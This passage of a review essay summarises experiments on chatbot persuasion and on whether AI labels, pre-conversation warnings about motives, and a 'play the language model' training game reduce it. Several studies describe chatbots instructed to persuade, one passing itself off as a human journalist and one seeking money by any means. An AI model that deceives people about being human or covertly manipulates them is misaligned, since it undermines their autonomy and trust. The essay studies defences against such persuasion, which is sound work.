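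*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment on 554 British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Those in the treated groups debated a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4, and some were led to think it was a person, such as a trainee journalist. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference. But the human version also came with a backstory, delays and spelling mistakes, and the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted it, so those who remained may have been easier to persuade.

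Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four Stanford experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought AI had written it. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave participants a message that opposed their own view, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some people that AI had written it and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from AI were also more willing to share it or look for more information, and felt less hostile towards the other side. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

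These results don't contradict the finding that labels left opinions unchanged, because someone can listen patiently to the case against vaccination and still reject it. But they are harder to reconcile with the COVID-19 study, whose participants thought the AI was less neutral than a person. Its researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), debaters who thought their opponent was an AI were also more likely to move towards its position. However, they guessed after the debate, so being persuaded may have affected their guess.

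Tormala points out that greater openness to AI would make inaccurate messages more persuasive, as well as accurate ones. If people assume that an AI isn't trying to persuade them, a label saying that AI wrote the text may even reassure them.

### A warning about motives

A warning can counter that assumption. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read that language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". They also read that models make honest mistakes but can have other motives, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

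Unlike a label, which identifies the author of a text, this warning describes what the author may be trying to do. It did not reveal that the chatbot in the experiment had instructions to change people's minds. A more specific version in the second experiment did reveal this, along with which side the chatbot would take, but it worked no better than the general warning.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% CI 36.8 to 59.5).

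That estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Attitudes in the unwarned groups moved by 8.42 points on average, and the pooled effect of a warning was 2.06 points, about a quarter as much. But the two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very imprecise. The chatbot also usually argued against a person's starting view, so some of the 8.42 points may come from extreme answers drifting towards the middle rather than from persuasion. In that case, the warning blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures suggest.

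The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI (estimated effect −0.83 points on a 100-point scale, 95% CI −2.35 to +0.69). People seem to have become more guarded in the conversation without becoming much more suspicious of AI in general.

Unlike the warning given before a conversation, the warnings about a slanted autocomplete did not reduce its influence. The conversation warning is hard to compare directly with the AI label, which came with a short message. Testing both with the same text would be a fairer comparison.

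### Whether a warning also blocks accurate information

Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not test whether warned people could still tell good arguments from bad ones. The people who were warned may have resisted both equally.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of warning people about a chatbot meant to correct their mistaken beliefs. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view, with instructions not to deceive or invent evidence.

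Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donation to Joe Biden's campaign and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump. The researchers used only genuine facts and photographs, and made Altman look like an opponent of either party by choosing which ones to show.

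Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the correction by 23% and 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger one. The stronger warning also made people write and argue more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot. It slightly reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again.

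A warning can therefore keep people from accepting some accurate information, though most of the correction survived even the stronger warning. Another group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct this, and should be treated as helpful tools. They changed their beliefs significantly more than either group that read a partisan warning. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, the notice did not mention manipulation or hidden motives, and such mentions may be what makes people resist. But telling conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds had not clearly weakened its corrections.

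A warning that halves the effect of every argument would help someone whose chatbot promotes a false theory and harm someone whose chatbot is correcting one. Researchers could test whether warnings reduce a misleading chatbot's influence more than a truthful one's by randomly assigning people to one or the other, with or without a warning.

### Playing the part of a language model

Training might teach people to judge a chatbot for themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. The game also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

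The researchers had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots based on ChatGPT-4o. One sought donations for Save the Children, another sought money by any means and for no cause, and the third recommended certain hotels. Players had 42% lower odds of paying or choosing a recommended hotel than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been.

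The result only just reached statistical significance, and the payments were imaginary, though the researchers asked people to treat them as real. The rate of persuasion fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, so the game seems to have made people more resistant in general. Fan and colleagues also see signs of better judgement. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more than the video group to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the game had affected who agreed to pay.

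It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but these ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Since the game mentioned manipulation, it may have acted partly as a long warning.

### Disliking the practice

People may object to a campaign's use of AI and still be just as easy for the campaign to persuade. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied such objections among 3,600 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to contact people. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

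The table shows how each feature changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Threatens my freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
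| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03, not reliable | −0.18, not reliable / −0.23 |

People felt that an attempt to persuade them threatened their freedom much more than the use of AI did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people instead object to AI because they think humans should do political campaigning. In the UK, using AI did more damage on several measures when the campaign aimed only to inform than when it aimed to persuade. A civic group offering neutral information through a chatbot might therefore lose more goodwill than a campaign that people already distrust.

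The participants in this study did not talk to a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure whether their opinions on the issue changed. The results are therefore compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, since a reader could think less of an organisation for using AI and still find its argument convincing. Participants also said they would be as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human, so a campaign that counted only replies might not notice the damage to its reputation.

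### What labels, warnings and training can do

On this evidence, a label on a written argument will show readers that AI wrote it but do little to make them less likely to be persuaded. Labels may still discourage campaigns from using AI, since the organisation behind the message could lose goodwill. The case for labelling images is stronger, because an image's origin affects whether it is evidence at all.

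A warning shown just before a conversation can make a chatbot less politically persuasive, perhaps by a quarter to a half, if it explains that the chatbot may have a motive. Both of Orchinik and Rand's experiments measured attitudes after a single conversation, and the warning might lose its effect once people have seen it many times. Someone also has to choose to display the warning, and a company that secretly slants its chatbot has no reason to.

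Training does not have this weakness, because people can use what they have learned with any chatbot. But the evidence for training comes from one small study that tested people soon after the game. Nobody yet knows whether they would remember the lesson months later, when an argument turns up in a chatbot's answer about something else.
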